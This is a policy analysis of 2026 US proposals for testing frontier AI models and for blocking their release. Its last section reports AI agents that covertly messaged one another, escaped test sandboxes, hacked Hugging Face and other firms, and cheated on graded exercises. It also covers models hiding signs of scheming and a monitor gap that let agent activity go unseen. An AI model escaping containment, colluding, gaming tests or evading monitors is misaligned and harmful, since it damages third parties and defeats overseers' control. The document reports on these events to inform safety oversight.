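Supporters like this arrangement because Congress doesn't have to choose the tests. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation calls the bill the most promising proposal so far for governing frontier risks, partly because it can adapt as models and methods change. Fathom, a group that promotes IVOs, wants verifiers to compete and be accountable for real-world outcomes. This is a good answer to the problem UK AISI had when models became too capable for its cyber tests, because an IVO with obsolete methods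 would have to update them or lose its licence.

An IVO also loses its licence if it misleads the government, departs seriously from its plan or stops being independent. The same happens if a model it verified turns out not to meet the standard, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. That exception is fair, but it gives an IVO worried about its licence a reason to recommend many remedies in case one later protects it.

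The threat of losing their licence matters because the bill largely protects IVOs from lawsuits. Victims could sue an IVO only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. They couldn't sue one for carelessly approving a model that then caused billions of dollars of damage. Some protection may be justified, since one catastrophe could bankrupt any verifier and few firms would take the work if they were fully exposed to lawsuits. But the bill leaves IVOs much less accountable for outcomes than Fathom's description suggests.

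Developers choose their own IVOs, and the bill's financial rules are stricter for compliance auditors, whose job is simpler. It bans payments to auditors that depend on the result, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The bill requires IVOs to disclose their funding and the Under Secretary to write rules on their conflicts of interest. Those rules could also ban payments that depend on the result, but IVOs would still want to be hired again, and competition might reward the most lenient IVO instead of the best.

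The bill provides two checks on IVOs. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to see whether an IVO's findings are sound, and the Government Accountability Office must report to Congress each year on whether IVOs are independent in practice.

All of this needs a capable office in the Commerce Department. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, argues that the bill does little to set one up. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that the earlier draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI. The FRONTIER Act has no comparable provision, and the fees developers pay under it cover only the cost of registering them.

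### Suspending a model

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if they found an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a catastrophic risk that is present or impending. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk largely follows California's but adds help with a cyber weapon, so it could cover an attack in which a criminal supervises the model throughout.

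An IVO that identified an imminent danger would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order, unless the Secretary explained in writing why there was no time.

A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. If Marlowe waited until day 10 to ask, the decision could come as late as day 40, which would leave five days to issue a final order before the provisional one expired. The Secretary can't issue another provisional order on the same facts.

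A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons, and expires after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but must make a new finding for each renewal. Breaking either kind of order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

Except for constitutional claims, a developer can't challenge a provisional order in court until there is a final one. Until then, the only review is a hearing run by the Secretary or an officer the Secretary picks. Once there is a final order, the developer can go to the federal district court in Washington, which can set the order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

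The suspension of Fable lasted 19 days, so under this bill it could have ended before any court considered whether it was justified. But the suspension order would have had to state the danger, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. Anthropic could have asked for the order to be lifted and received an answer within 14 days. Officials would also have had to connect Amazon's bypass to a possible catastrophe, which would have been hard if much weaker models could find the same flaws.

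The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This is meant to prevent improvised measures like the export letter, but officials might get around it by giving a different reason, as Lutnick's stated concern was foreign military intelligence. Anthropic could reply that the real reason was fear of a cyber catastrophe, and the clause applies even if that fear was only a substantial part of the reason, but a judge would have to decide which account was true.

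### Size as a stand-in for risk

Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsors the bill, says it concentrates on a handful of companies and lets smaller innovators build technology instead of dealing with red tape (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Basing duties on size also means that a company can predict its tier from its accounts, and officials can check those accounts without testing a model. Size is also a rough guide to danger, since the most capable models have needed a lot of expensive computation.

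But a smaller developer can build a dangerous model. Suppose Fenwick's first release is as good at hacking as Mythos. Fenwick would need no framework, audit or IVO. Emergency orders apply to every tier, so the Secretary could suspend the model, but might not learn of the danger until Fenwick reported an incident. If better methods had kept Fenwick below 10^26 operations, even the emergency power wouldn't apply.

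Revenue is a weaker measure than spending because it mainly shows whether a developer has found customers, while spending is at least connected to what the developer can build. Revenue tests are usually meant to spare companies that can't afford compliance, but a company that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford an annual audit. Fenwick's most important tests come before its first release, when it may have hardly any revenue. Dropping the revenue condition from tier two would fix this without affecting ordinary start-ups.

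That would still leave cheaper but dangerous models uncovered. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so covering a smaller developer would take another act of Congress. A more flexible remedy would be to let the Under Secretary order an IVO assessment of any frontier developer after a serious incident or a worrying government test. The bill already allows this for tier three. Extending it to Fenwick would use more of the scarce verifiers' time, but only when there was a specific reason to look.

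### The dispute over state law

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers.

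Obernolte and Trahan's first proposal, a June 2026 discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, was broader and would have barred states from regulating model development for three years. More than 200 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, asked Congress to remove that ban, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) called the draft the best attempt yet at a federal framework, but thought Congress should pass it only with narrower limits on the states and somewhat stronger federal powers. The July bill covers fewer subjects, but its limits on the states never expire.

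The sponsors mainly argue that companies need one national standard instead of fifty. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned that a patchwork of state laws could make the United States fall behind China. The three state laws are too similar to be much of a patchwork yet, but a company could eventually face several audits that cover similar questions in different ways.

ARI's strongest objection is that the limits on states would apply immediately, while developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks and hire compliance auditors. The largest developers would have even longer to hire an IVO. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the developers' deadline is a year after the government first licenses an IVO with room for a client. Even if it issued that licence on the day the rules were ready, the deadline would be about 18 months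 after the law passed. In the meantime, California might be unable to enforce duties that developers already have. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement begins.

Two pieces of wording could also cause trouble. The bill stops states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and California could argue that SB 53's obligations aren't new. The sponsors clearly intended to reach SB 53, so they should remove "new" or explain it. The clause on incident reporting covers safety incidents involving any AI model, not just frontier models, so a state might be unable to require reports from a small developer that has no federal duty to report. ARI raises a similar concern about laws that protect patients and consumers.

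### Prospects in the new Congress

The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December as part of a larger package. By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties.

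Some parts of the bill have support beyond its sponsors. OpenAI endorsed compulsory outside audits in September, the first time it had backed a federal requirement of this kind, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported. OpenAI supported only parts of the bill, and Anthropic has a competing draft. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, told Saxena's audience that large developers and safety advocates both favour disclosure and outside audits. One of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, calls it "not perfect" and only a first step.

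The November elections gave Democrats control of the next Congress, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If the bill doesn't pass before the present Congress ends in early January, someone will have to reintroduce it. In June the co-chairs of a House commission on AI, including Democrat Ted Lieu of California, said the sponsors' draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). Lieu instead wants a law that would require developers to be able to shut down their systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose banning the release of superintelligence and pausing advanced development until a new safety agency exists. Crowell & Moring expects Democrats to push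 for rules on frontier models but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

Trahan is reportedly rewriting her bill. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting, and developers would have to disclose any recursive self-improvement (AI doing most of the work of developing its own successors) and have it audited. Illinois could keep any tougher audit requirement it had, but the federal 72-hour deadline would probably replace California's 15-day deadline for reporting most incidents.

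The change would address much of the states' complaint by giving up the single national standard that attracted Republicans. Obernolte had not agreed to it by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats could pass her version in the House on their own. In the Senate they would need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of both chambers.

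## Three proposals for a required test, and who may block a release

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could usually release a model even if its IVO had found the safeguards inadequate. Three other proposals from 2026 would also require testing, but they differ on what should follow a bad result. OpenAI would let the developer release the model anyway, as long as it published the findings. Anthropic would let the government ask a judge to stop the release. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton 2026), a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, would keep the model off the market until a reviewer had judged it safe.

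### OpenAI's test without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) came out on 2 June, the day President Trump signed the executive order that kept government testing voluntary. OpenAI asked Congress to go further and require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before their public release. CAISI would examine a model's abilities and safeguards, judge how much risk remained in the finished product, and recommend improvements. It would have no power to approve or block the release, which would be the developer's decision. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them.

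Even without a veto, OpenAI's plan would change a good deal. At present a developer can decline a CAISI test, and the public may never see the results if it accepts. Under the plan, a company that ignored a warning would have to do so openly. The people it harmed could then try to use the warning in court, since OpenAI also opposes any blanket protection from liability. Federal agencies could not use a frontier model that had never been through a recognised evaluation. Officials would also gain little leverage over companies they disliked, because they could not withhold permission for a release. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thought the document far exceeded expectations, though much would depend on the details.

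Under OpenAI's proposal, the duty to test would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, but OpenAI doesn't say who would decide that. CAISI would then have a fixed period, set by Congress, for each evaluation. If it ran out of time because it lacked people, computers or anything else, the developer could release the model "without penalty".

Suppose CAISI has two teams, each evaluation takes one team 25 days, and the deadline is 30 days. The teams could complete about 29 evaluations a year, probably more than a handful of developers would need, but they would still miss the deadline if three models arrived on the same day. They would finish two on day 25 and only then start the third. Its developer could release it five days later, with only a fifth of the evaluation done.

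With more staff, CAISI would rarely miss a deadline. Sexton puts its budget at $15 million a year and wants at least $100 million. Most of the extra money would have to go to staff and secure computers, because testing a finished model takes much less computation than training one, and the experts who can do it could earn more at the companies they would be testing.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an Institute for Security and Technology commentary with the same title as OpenAI's document, argues that the compulsory test would be closer to advisory in practice. CAISI would be a well-funded government red team whose findings the developer had to publish. Khan thinks publicity and liability could work for most of the framework but are weakest against catastrophes. A court can't undo a biological attack, and disclosure doesn't stop a developer that has decided to release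 its model. The deadline makes this worse because the rule is weakest when CAISI is busiest.

Khan suggests that if CAISI misses its deadline, it could get a time-limited extension instead of the release being permitted automatically. In the example, a 20-day extension would be just long enough for CAISI to finish the delayed evaluation. The evaluation period should also start only when CAISI has working access to the model, because otherwise a developer could gain by providing access late.

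OpenAI has a good reason to want a deadline. Without one, an understaffed office could hold up a harmless model for months. That summer, the company's GPT-5.6 Sol waited 13 days for general release under a process with no published rules. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asked for a "consistent and repeatable" approach in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). A fixed-length extension would meet that concern nearly as well as automatic permission does.

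Khan also worries about what CAISI would measure. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or progress towards recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI wants CAISI to develop methods with the developers' help. Some of that help is unavoidable, since the companies employ many of the experts, but whoever designs a test strongly influences which models look dangerous. Khan wants the methods published and independently checked, with CAISI keeping the final say. OpenAI's plan also relies on certified private assessors for periodic reviews. Khan points out that with only about five frontier developers, the government could do those reviews itself, perhaps sooner and with fewer conflicts of interest.

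### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework eight days after OpenAI's blueprint. The framework would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. It would therefore cover such a developer that spends enough on research, even before it has any customers. The FRONTIER Act would leave that developer in its lowest tier.

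Developers would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the others worse. They would publish a summary of the results, and a risk report at least every six months. An outside evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, get access to the developer's most capable models, and publish a review, including any disagreement about the level of risk. The framework ties this review to the regular risk report and does not require the evaluator to finish before each release.

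Anthropic offers lawmakers several options for stopping dangerous models. Under one of them, a government agency could act if it found any of these violations:

- the developer had not completed and published the required reports
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards

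The agency could seek a fine, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

Treating too little time or access for evaluators as a violation is valuable. Outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, and such a rule might have obliged Anthropic to give them longer.

Anthropic also lists ways to restrain the agency. The law could make the agency go to court for every remedy, and could forbid it to act on its own assessment of a model's risk. That ban would have a serious drawback. If CAISI's tests showed a grave danger but the developer and its evaluator saw none, officials couldn't act on CAISI's result.

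In October, Anthropic privately circulated a draft bill based on the framework, and Politico obtained a copy. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government stop the release or use of a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, and it would have to threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage.

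Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess developers periodically. If they found an imminent danger, they would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the department couldn't suspend the model on its own and would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to do so. No other agency could suspend a model at all.

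### Is the bar too high?

The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* describes the thresholds of $1 billion and 50 people as high. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, notes that none of the incidents recently disclosed by leading laboratories had caused that much damage or widespread deaths. But the thresholds apply to the harm a model might do, so a judge need not wait for a billion-dollar attack. The power might therefore have been useful against the break-ins of 2026, because a break-in that did little damage could be evidence that a much worse one was likely.

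Anthropic's figures match those in California's SB 53, so they are familiar to companies and lawmakers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic gives a broader reason for keeping the power to block models narrow, which is to prevent government overreach. That is a good reason to limit the grounds for blocking a model, but SB 53 uses the figures to define the risks that a company must address in its framework and reports. If the definition is too narrow, the public learns less than it should under SB 53, while under Anthropic's bill a dangerous model stays on sale.

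The requirement that the risk be imminent may matter more than the amounts. Before a release, an attacker has yet to get the model, choose a target and carry out the attack, so a strict judge might find that no harm was imminent. A more flexible judge could find imminent harm if the release was days away and criminals were likely to use the model at once. Neely (2026), a governance adviser, expects the bill's fate to depend on details such as the meaning of "imminent" and the burden of proof, according to the blog post *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders also require an imminent risk, so critics can't cite this requirement alone as a reason to prefer that bill.

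A hacking model could also do great damage through many smaller attacks. If it helped criminals carry out 200 attacks that cost $10 million each, the total damage would be $2 billion, but each attack would reach only 1% of the threshold. California counts only harm from a single incident, and if Anthropic's bill does the same, a judge could not add the attacks together. A limit on total expected damage would cover this case, though a violation would be harder to prove.

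*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports two main criticisms of the draft by Shakeel Hashim, who compared it with the FRONTIER Act for the publication Transformer. Hashim says the draft makes a model much harder to block and sets no standards or licensing for evaluators, who can certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Bullock also called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier laboratories had done.

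These two weaknesses make each other worse. The government's case would probably rely heavily on the evaluator's report, and the developer could pay the evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. A lenient evaluator could decide that a danger was serious but not imminent, and would then have nothing to report within 72 hours. Anthropic's June framework had better ideas, including licences, a common fund to pay evaluators, and random assignment of highly rated evaluators in high-stakes cases. Random assignment would help most with Bullock's problem, because evaluators can't win clients by being lenient if clients don't choose them.

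Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that the aim was to let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, backed by an independent evaluator's assessment. That is broader than the wording in the press reports, since a model can have poor safeguards without posing an imminent threat. If Anthropic means the broader version, it should rewrite the bill to match.

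### Third Way's permission before release

Third Way's plan is the closest of the three to a licence. Before each launch, a reviewer would have to decide whether the model was safe to release, and a model that failed would stay off the market. The reviewer would consult intelligence agencies in case classified information affected the decision. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get access before the public. Any decision to block or release a model would last for a limited time and be reversible where possible. A refusal is easier to reverse than an approval, since officials can't retrieve a model that people have already downloaded.

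Sexton argues that the government already has a veto in practice and uses it without clear rules. It suspended Fable after Amazon reported one bypass, without a systematic evaluation showing that Fable was more dangerous than other models. A required review would at least make officials ask the same question about every developer's model.

The reviewer could be CAISI or a licensed IVO. CAISI could use classified information more easily, but it might take longer to review a model than the developer takes to build the next one, and a president could press it to favour or punish a company. An IVO would be less exposed to pressure from the White House, but it would depend on fees from developers and might approve their models without proper scrutiny. Sexton considers either better than the present arrangement.

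The memo doesn't set a deadline or define "safe". A reviewer who required proof that a model posed no serious danger would approve very little, because tests can't supply that proof, while one who blocked only proven dangers would approve nearly everything. Congress would have to set a standard between these two or leave the choice to the reviewer.

### One uncertain model under all three plans

Marlowe, the invented company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier, finishes a model called Kestrel and plans to release it to the public 30 days later. By day 12, Kestrel has taken over a simulated company network in two of ten attempts in early tests. The network had no active defenders, so the testers build a harder one. They finish testing on day 40, when Kestrel has succeeded in one of ten attempts on the new network. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be below 1% or above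 40%. The experts estimate a 0.5% to 5% chance that releasing Kestrel would lead to a $20 billion cyberattack.

The proposals leave some time limits unspecified, so this example assumes that CAISI has 30 days under OpenAI's plan, that a refusal under Third Way's plan lasts 60 days, and that the testers do the same work under each proposal.

| Day | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's October draft | Third Way's memo |
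|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Marlowe gives Kestrel to CAISI | Marlowe tests Kestrel and gives it to an evaluator | Marlowe gives Kestrel to the reviewer |
| 12 | CAISI can suggest safeguards | The evaluator continues its assessment | The reviewer can let trusted defenders use Kestrel |
| 30 | CAISI misses its deadline and Marlowe can release Kestrel | Marlowe can release Kestrel | Kestrel stays off the market |
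| 40 | CAISI finishes its tests | The evaluator decides whether the danger is imminent | The reviewer refuses permission for 60 days |
| 43 | No further step | If the danger is imminent, the evaluator must have told the Commerce Department | The refusal continues |
| 100 | No further step | No fixed step | The refusal expires and the reviewer must decide again |

Under OpenAI's plan, the public could have been using Kestrel for ten days before CAISI finished the harder test. If CAISI had finished on time, Marlowe would have had to publish the findings and its response, but could still have released the model that day. A ten-day extension would have given Marlowe the results before it decided whether to release the model.

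Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator might well conclude that a danger this uncertain wasn't imminent, and then the Commerce Department would receive no urgent report. If the evaluator did report on day 43, the department would still have to prepare a case. If it went to court on day 50 and the judge suspended the model a week later, the public would already have had the model for 27 days. The June framework might have let the department act on weaker evidence, because it could have argued that a 5% chance of catastrophe was "significant" without showing that the catastrophe was imminent.

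Third Way's plan gives defenders 88 days with Kestrel to find and repair flaws in their own systems before the refusal expires. But the public waits at least 70 days longer than Marlowe planned. If Kestrel is harmless, doctors, programmers and other users go without a useful model for more than two months. The wait could be much longer if the reviewer were as slow as an understaffed CAISI might be.

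The evidence about Kestrel is the same in all three cases, but the outcome depends on the default when the tests are inconclusive. OpenAI and Anthropic would let the release go ahead, while Third Way would hold it back. A slow evaluator therefore exposes the public to more risk under the first two plans and hurts the developer and its customers more under Third Way's.

### Rules written by the companies they would bind

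OpenAI and Anthropic would both have to follow the rules they propose. Neely warns that a regulated party tends to propose standards it can meet. Under OpenAI's plan, the company would have a predictable release date and no official could refuse permission. The plan would also replace state laws on the same risks. Anthropic's draft would have required the Commerce Department to ask a judge before suspending Fable, and the department would probably have lost because Amazon's bypass seems to have added little harm.

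A company's interest in a rule is a reason to read it carefully, but it doesn't make the rule wrong. A judge might have prevented a poorly justified suspension, which would have helped Fable's users as well as Anthropic. Both companies also propose measures that could hurt them. OpenAI would have to publish the government's criticism of its models. Anthropic's framework would let evaluators publicly dispute a company's conclusions, and would set fines that grow with the company's worldwide revenue.

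Anthropic's position weakened in places between June and October, and those changes deserve the most suspicion. In June, Anthropic wrote that Congress should override state laws only if the federal regime was at least as strong as the strongest measures in its framework. The October draft would override state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting without requiring licences for evaluators. Cimino replied that the draft left out some ideas the company would like to see in law, and that some members of Congress wouldn't support a bill without limits on regulation. Anthropic promised to revise the wording so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model.

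thezvi answers that a company that circulates a bill is telling lawmakers what it is asking for. This is a fair objection, because lawmakers may treat a leading developer's draft as the most they can expect the industry to accept. Third Way has no model of its own to protect, but its memo is also much less detailed than either company's proposal. Lawmakers need the companies' technical knowledge to write workable rules, and they can use it without letting the companies decide how much danger is enough to stop a release.

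### Who should decide, and on what evidence

A judge is a good check on a government that might punish a company for an unrelated quarrel, because the government has to present evidence and the company can challenge it. But judges aren't experts in hacking or biology, and a careful hearing takes time. Anthropic's June framework includes a sensible compromise for emergencies, in which a temporary restriction ends after a set period unless a court upholds it. The FRONTIER Act also begins with a temporary order, but the Commerce Secretary can make it final before any court has considered the danger.

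The evidence needed should depend on how long the model will be unavailable. Suppose that each day without Kestrel costs Marlowe and the public $20 million, and that the attack would do $20 billion of damage. If $r$ is the chance that a delay of $d$ days would prevent the attack, the delay is worth its cost when

$$r \times 20{,}000 > d \times 20,$$

with both sides in millions of dollars. This simplifies to $r > d/1{,}000$. A ten-day extension is worthwhile if it has more than a 1% chance of preventing the attack, whereas a 70-day delay needs more than a 7% chance.

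$r$ can't be higher than the chance of an attack, which the experts put between 0.5% and 5%, because a delay can only prevent an attack that would otherwise happen. The ten-day extension could therefore be justified, especially if the harder test might reveal a flaw that Marlowe could fix, but the 70-day delay could not be unless new evidence raised the estimate. The numbers are invented, and it is much harder to put a price on deaths than on lost sales. Still, the comparison supports letting officials order a short pause on preliminary evidence but requiring them to persuade a judge with stronger evidence before they order a longer one.

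The judge should also be able to consider CAISI's own tests, although one of the limits in Anthropic's June framework would rule them out as a basis for action. In a dispute over Kestrel, CAISI might be the only tester that Marlowe hadn't paid.

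## The test incidents of 2026 and the case for testing before internal use

OpenAI and Third Way both propose a compulsory test just before a model's public release. But OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, so neither test would have applied to it.

### How models got out of their tests

OpenAI gave its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In May and June, it was training several research models for internal use. Agents running on these models found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet, although OpenAI hadn't enabled either in many of the training environments. One internal team noticed some of this in late May. In early July, the agents' activity brought down an internal service. The security team rebuilt it, but the leaders of that response didn't realise what the messages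 meant. OpenAI then resumed testing how well its models could hack.

The test had 898 exercises, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. By 8 July, agents that were stuck had set up a new message board, where they shared discoveries and divided up the work. About 93% of the exercises they discussed there were among the 198 unsolved ones. The agents searched for answers on other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's, where they exploited security flaws and obtained some private data. Most of them had already got the correct answers by cheating, but they kept going because they believed the grading program would also check how they had found the answers. OpenAI's version didn't do this. Some agents declined to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

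OpenAI's monitoring flagged the attack on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its own role on 21 July. In November, California's attorney general sued the company, alleging that the break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had entered the production systems of three organisations during hacking tests. Mistakes in setting up the test environments had left the models with internet access, and the incidents went undetected at first. A similar mistake reportedly let one of Meta's models compromise another company's systems, in an incident that became public in August. UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs, so at most 16% of the runs included one.

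### Why a test at release comes too late

Developers use a new model internally long before they sell it. Staff have it write code and run experiments, and it may help to train, test and monitor other models. METR argued in January 2025 that pre-deployment testing was inadequate for this reason. Summaries of internal use submitted under SB 53 give California officials some view of this period, but normally only every three months.

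A late test can also miss problems that an earlier one would have found. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes how signs of scheming can grow during training and then disappear from a model's written reasoning, so that the finished model looks better than a copy saved halfway through. During one stage of training OpenAI's o3, a measure of how often the model's reasoning mentioned a test rose from 2% to over 20%. The developer's own tests may not catch the problem either. Anthropic's automated tests found no severe misalignment in a model called Hacker-Opus, even though it was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

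OpenAI's agents misbehaved during training and during testing itself, so a single test before internal use would not be enough. It makes more sense to check a model each time its access expands, such as when it gains the ability to run code, is connected to other systems, or becomes part of the staff's daily work. At each step, the developer would show that its isolation and monitoring worked before testing the model.

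Researchers could reasonably object that this would slow them down, since they change their models constantly. But one check of a test environment can cover many versions of a model, and evaluators can test saved copies while training continues. OpenAI has already accepted part of the idea. When a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools, the company now requires automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning during all reinforcement learning and all evaluations.

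### The danger in the tests themselves

Testers weaken a model's safeguards, set it very hard tasks and let it try for a long time to find out the worst it can do, so the model is at its most dangerous during these tests. When OpenAI later added the instructions and controls that ChatGPT's customers get, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the exercises fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI used monitors to read the reasoning of most of its staff's coding agents, but did not use them on these tests. It believes its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

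A law that multiplies such tests could therefore multiply the accidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law has five organisations each run 2,000 hacking tests, and that a model escapes once in 100,000 runs. The expected number of escapes is

$$5 \times 2{,}000 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} = 0.1.$$

If one of the five has a badly built test environment, from which the model escapes once in 1,000 runs, the expected number becomes

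$$4 \times 2{,}000 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} + 2{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = 2.08.$$

Nearly all the danger now comes from the one careless tester. The calculation probably also understates the danger from the other testers, because it treats each run as independent, but OpenAI's agents told one another how to get out.

These incidents are a reason to set standards for the place where a test happens as well as for the test itself. They are not a good argument for leaving models untested, since an untested model has the same abilities and its developer knows less about them. Testers can't simply turn all the safeguards back on, but they can keep the monitors running, which observe the model without helping or refusing it, and stop the test when something goes wrong. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after one of its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes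 that the alert is false.

Anthropic paused hacking tests of its unreleased models by outside organisations, then resumed them with stronger test systems and new requirements for those organisations, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. The requirements are sensible, but small evaluators may struggle to build systems that can contain a model like Mythos. Letting them work on the developer's premises or in a shared secure facility would spare them from building their own.

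### Evaluators at a desk inside the company

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models remotely, by sending questions through an interface and reading the answers. Charnock and colleagues call this "black-box" testing in their January paper on access. It can show that a model is able to break into a practice network, but it gives almost no evidence about whether the developer would notice if the model broke into a real one, because that depends on the developer's monitors, passwords and staff.

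In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. In their September paper, Charnock and colleagues want them to examine three things first:

- internal monitoring, including whether it covers all the important activity of AI agents and whether anyone acts on the alerts
- security permissions, including whether agents can reach more than their tasks require or get around their restrictions
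- model alignment, from training through to use, and whether today's methods are likely to work on the next models

There was already some evidence that embedded assessment works. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. METR found that changing a single setting could make an agent's activity look like something the monitors didn't cover, a flaw it thought would be very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's systems. Another fault had left some agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within a day of hearing about it. In October METR reported that it had also found several new weaknesses in a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out with a colleague from Redwood Research, another non-profit. Nobody seems to have tried an embedded assessment of security permissions yet.

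The Hugging Face break-in shows how much an outside investigation depends on its terms. METR and Redwood had six days at OpenAI's offices. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July for their 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the earlier weeks, when OpenAI missed several warning signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats those missed signs as the main news in OpenAI's own report.

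Charnock and colleagues propose giving evaluators the same access as the developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. This would include live systems, saved copies of models, incident records, meetings and internal messages. The developer would have to give a specific reason for refusing any request. The evaluators would stay permanently, because a company's systems change too fast for occasional visits to reveal much about the months in between.

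At least every three months, the evaluators would publish a detailed report with their evidence, their doubts and any recommendations the company hadn't yet addressed. The company could correct factual errors and remove sensitive details, but couldn't remove a finding just because it was embarrassing. The evaluators would decide the final text and say whether the cuts affected their conclusions. The company would publish a separate plan for what it intended to fix.

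**Escalation.** Findings would go to a named senior employee responsible for safety, and serious or unresolved ones to the board or a similar body. Later, evaluators could take the most serious cases to a government agency, though Charnock and colleagues expect this to be hard to arrange while the assessments are voluntary. Escalation is probably the most important of these terms. The agents went from a new message board into Hugging Face's systems in about four days, so a quarterly report would have come far too late. In May, a colleague who could take a strange message straight to someone with the power to stop the tests might have made a difference. The evaluators themselves would still have no blocking power.

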